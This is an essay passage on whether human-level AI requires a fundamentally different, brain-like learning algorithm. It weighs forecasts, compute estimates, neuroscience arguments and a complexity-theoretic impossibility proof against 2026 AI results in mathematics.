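The boldest prediction comes from a pseudonymous essayist, lsusr (2021), in *[Prediction] We are in an Algorithmic Overhang*. In lsusr's view, neural networks use data so inefficiently that no amount of scaling will let them beat people in every field outside robotics. The essayist believes the brain uses a radically different core learning algorithm, which would fit into a handful of papers like Einstein's from 1905. Within ten years of those papers, lsusr predicts, chips will run the algorithm at scale, and within another ten a start-up will be able to afford a system smarter than anyone alive.

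The post offers this as a public prediction and gives little evidence for it. When a reader asked how confident the author was, lsusr answered "at least 10%". Another reader thought it 95% likely that current networks have the weakness lsusr describes and 60% likely that the brain's algorithm is radically different, but well under 5% likely that chips would run that algorithm so soon.

Byrnes (2021), in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, worked out what would follow if the brain's learning algorithm were fundamentally different and researchers eventually understood it. Byrnes did not fully endorse these assumptions. Thirty years is about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, so a brain performs

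10<sup>15</sup> × 10<sup>9</sup> = 10<sup>24</sup> operations

on its way to adulthood. That much computation cost about $10 million in 2019. Byrnes thought it plausible, meaning a chance of more than 25 per cent, that training would cost less than that and that the technology would mature within ten years of the discovery.

Byrnes was responding to Ajeya Cotra's report forecasting AI progress. Cotra doubted that a human lifetime's computation could be enough, partly because companies could already afford it and hadn't produced such a system. Byrnes replied that companies can't use an algorithm nobody has discovered.

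Cotra also multiplied the brain's operations by about 1,000, to allow for machines being less efficient. Byrnes expected a machine to need fewer operations than the estimate for the brain, because it could run the algorithm directly instead of simulating neurons. Some circuits of neurons, for example, produce a steady rhythm. A simulation might have to track 30 neurons and all their connections, while a program could get the same rhythm from one line:

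y = sin(ωt + φ).

This is a good reason to think that a brain-like algorithm would need little computation. It doesn't show that such an algorithm exists, because Byrnes assumed that at the start. Training runs of 10<sup>24</sup> operations are now routine, so a shortage of computation no longer explains why machines learn less efficiently than people. The remaining explanations include a missing algorithm, the kind of data used in training, and the amount of computation used on each example.

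Subutai Ahmad, chief technology officer of Numenta, a company that bases its AI research on neuroscience, directly links the case for new algorithms to speed. In the debate with Fusi, Ahmad said that the context for a person's next word is their entire life, yet the time they take to produce that word doesn't depend on how long the context is. A transformer compares every token with every other in every layer, which Ahmad called "very brute force".

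But a person's life is more like a model's training data than the text in its prompt. Training on 15.5 trillion tokens doesn't make Kimi K2 spend longer on each word, because training has already turned those tokens into a fixed set of parameters, much as experience changes the connections in a brain. A transformer slows down as the current text gets longer because it keeps all of that text, most of which a person would forget. Fusi gave the example of someone who mentions a password and then reads the *Odyssey* aloud for five or six hours. A transformer could still find the password at the end, but most people would have forgotten it. Fusi therefore doubts that anyone can compare the efficiency of two systems that do such different things.

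Ahmad's points about learning are stronger. Burger described someone who repairs an uneven step on their basement stairs. The first time down, they stumble because they expect the old height, but by the third or fourth time they hardly notice. The brain learns this almost at once, without disturbing its other knowledge. Ahmad cited a study of adult mice in which about 30 per cent of the synapses in one part of the brain disappeared within four days, while a similar number of new ones formed. Most of these were weak, and the strong ones stayed. Ahmad theorises that the brain constantly makes tentative connections and keeps those that prove useful.

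A language model's parameters, by contrast, normally stay fixed while people use it. It can apply new information from its prompt and save notes to read later, but neither changes what it learned in training. Ahmad concludes that a brain-like route to AI requires fundamentally rethinking learning algorithms, training and possibly hardware.

Fusi and Ahmad disagree less than their starting points suggest. Fusi considers current models intelligent but uneven, since they can prove difficult theorems and still fail at simple tasks, and wants to rethink parts of their design and training. Fusi objects, for example, that a model in its main phase of training gets the right answer after every word it predicts, whereas people don't get such feedback after every thought. Fusi expects that changes to existing methods can extend what models do, while Ahmad expects the most capable systems to come from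 a very different approach.

### Do brains and networks learn alike?

Jacob Cannell, whose argument about the brain's energy use appears in the previous section, thinks brains and artificial networks are similar learners that differ mainly in scale. In Cannell's model, the abilities of a good learning system are proportional to

P = C × T,

where C is the number of operations in each step of learning and T is the number of steps. P is then the computation that a brain performs over a lifetime or a network performs in training. Cannell estimates 10<sup>17</sup> operations for a honey bee, 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> for a cat, 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> for the language model GPT-3 and 10<sup>25</sup> for a human. The order roughly matches what each can do.

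Some biological evidence supports this view. The human brain has the same main parts as other primates' brains, and evolution had little time to add a new design after our ancestors separated from theirs. Researchers have also found that activity inside language models resembles activity in the brain's language areas. If scale explains most of the difference between monkeys and people, it might also explain most of the gap between early neural networks and people.

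But the model has a serious weakness, because computation produces intelligence only if the system has a good way to learn. Cannell's own list includes the computers that secured the Ethereum cryptocurrency, which performed 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations and learned nothing. Cannell restricts the formula to sufficiently flexible and efficient methods, but whether current networks qualify is the question in dispute. Cannell accepts that some new algorithmic ideas may be necessary.

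The biological evidence is also compatible with Ahmad's position. Ahmad points out that the cortex consists of roughly 100,000 similar units, called cortical columns, and that a mouse's columns closely resemble a human's. On this view too, evolution made animals more intelligent by adding more of the same units. But those units could still use a learning algorithm unlike anything in a transformer.

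Similar activity also does not prove that two systems work in the same way. An article from Radboud University compares AI models to tide tables, which predicted the tides long before anyone understood what causes them.

Evolution's contribution to the brain is closer to the research that produced the transformer's design than to training a particular model. Counting all of evolution as the brain's training would therefore misleadingly make the brain look like a very inefficient learner.

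### Is human-like behaviour too hard to learn?

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that no possible method can learn human-like behaviour from data in a realistic time. If that were true, neither more computation nor a better learning algorithm would help.

They imagine an engineer with perfect data. Each example pairs a situation, s, with something a person might do in it. The engineer must find a program, within some size limit, that chooses suitable behaviours slightly more often than chance:

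probability of a suitable choice ≥ |B<sub>s</sub>|/|B| + ε(n).

Here |B| is the number of possible behaviours, |B<sub>s</sub>| is the number that suit the situation, and n is the length of the situation's description. The margin ε(n) can be small, but it must not shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/n. If 5 of 100 behaviours are suitable, guessing succeeds 5 per cent of the time, and a program that reached 6 per cent could be good enough.

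The proof relies on a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives strings of n bits, each labeled 0 or 1. They know that either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing, and they have to find out which. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this is intractable, given the usual assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast solution.

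Now suppose that a fast method for learning human-like behaviour did exist. It could solve the puzzle as follows:

1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
2. Run the learning method on them several times.
3. Test each resulting program on fresh examples and keep the best one.
4. If that program clearly beats guessing, conclude that a perfect program exists. If not, conclude that none does.

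If the learning method existed, all four steps would be fast, and together they would solve the puzzle quickly. But the puzzle has no fast solution, so the method can't exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that seems human-like only until someone tests it rigorously.

Even if the proof worked, it would not support the search for a brain-like learning algorithm, because it would rule out such an algorithm too. Children come to behave like the people around them within a couple of decades, so something would then have to make their task easier than the formal one, such as helpful structure in the brain they are born with or in the behaviour they observe.

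The main objection rests on the second possibility. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the learning method only has to work on human behaviour, but the proof applies it to whatever data the puzzle supplies. Human behaviour has a lot of structure. Moves in a chess game, for instance, follow the rules of chess. The puzzle's labels could come from a cryptographic function designed to hide every pattern, and a method that learns chess moves well may fail completely on those.

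The same proof would also show that no method can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, although neural networks do this well. It would even apply to deciding whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is trivial. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling one logic puzzle hard because puzzles of its general type are NP-hard.

The objection is convincing. A repaired proof would need a precise mathematical definition of human-like behaviour and would have to account for inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to find some patterns more easily than others. No method learns every kind of data well, but a network designed for images learns quickly from photographs because its design suits them. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved human-like behaviour to be unlearnable, not that it is learnable.

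### What current methods achieved in 2026

In November 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude helped the mathematician Levent Alpöge prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

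According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is very unlike one a person would write. Romero (2026) says in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages.

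Williams also reports that in September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger solution on the day of the Riemann announcement.

These results show that current methods can do more than repeat what people already know. They also weaken Ahmad's doubt that a transformer could match Einstein's discoveries, although proving an old conjecture is different from inventing a new physical theory. They don't show that the models learn efficiently, because a model can excel at mathematics even if it needed thousands of times more text than a person to learn it. Mathematics also suits current methods, because a program like Lean can reject any faulty step and the model can try again.

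Success in mathematics doesn't carry over to every task. About six months before the Riemann proof, the most advanced systems had scored under 1 per cent on the ARC Prize Foundation's puzzle games. A missing algorithm or too little training on such tasks could explain the low scores, but slow hardware can't.

Developers have already made large efficiency gains while still using neural networks. Because Kimi K2 runs only a few of its experts for each token, its training took about a thirtieth of the computation that using every parameter would have needed. Gains this large make it hard to rule out closing the gap by improving current methods. But this one reduced only computation, and the model still needed far more language than a person hears.

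### When is an algorithm fundamentally different?

Computer scientists usually call two methods different algorithms if they reach the answer by different steps. Binary search and reading through a list are different in this sense, and so are full attention and linear attention, whose work grows at different rates as the input gets longer. By this standard, AI developers introduce new algorithms every year, and almost nobody denies that they will need more.

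Byrnes means something stricter by "fundamentally different". A system that learned by inferring programs to explain its data might qualify, but a new network design or a small change to the training procedure wouldn't. The claim that AI needs an algorithm that is different in this stricter sense is much more interesting, but nobody has established it.

A series of small changes could still lead to something fundamentally different. In their debate, Burger and colleagues considered a machine made of 100,000 small transformers, each of which learns from its own patch of sensory data. Burger asked whether such a machine could do what the brain's cortical columns do. Ahmad thought it would still lack three things:

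- It would have to act and learn from the results. A recording of someone's day stops being useful as soon as the machine does something the person didn't do.
- It would have to keep learning all the time.
- Each part would have to learn from its own predictions, instead of from one error signal that passes back through the whole network.

Developers could add these one at a time. Many systems already learn by acting, as AlphaStar did when it played against itself. A later system might update its parameters during use, and one after that might replace the single error signal with many local ones. The final system would use something close to Ahmad's brain-like algorithm, even though each version improved only modestly on the last.

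Some differences are also a matter of degree. Burger and Ahmad estimate that about 1 per cent of the neurons in a region of the cortex are active at any moment, and that about 1 per cent of the possible connections between them exist. Multiplying the two gives 0.01 per cent of a fully connected network. Kimi K2.5 uses about 3 per cent of its parameters for each token. Getting from 3 per cent to 0.01 per cent might take only better routing, or an entirely new way to train the network.

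Testing what a learning method can do is easier than agreeing on whether it is fundamentally new. Researchers could train a model on no more than 1.4 billion tokens and see whether it speaks and reasons as well as an adult. They could also count how many rounds it needs to master an unfamiliar game, and check whether it keeps its old skills as it learns new ones. None of these tests depends on how quickly the model answers. If neural networks pass them after a series of ordinary improvements, lsusr's prediction is wrong, but if they make no progress for years and a method built on other principles succeeds, it is largely right.
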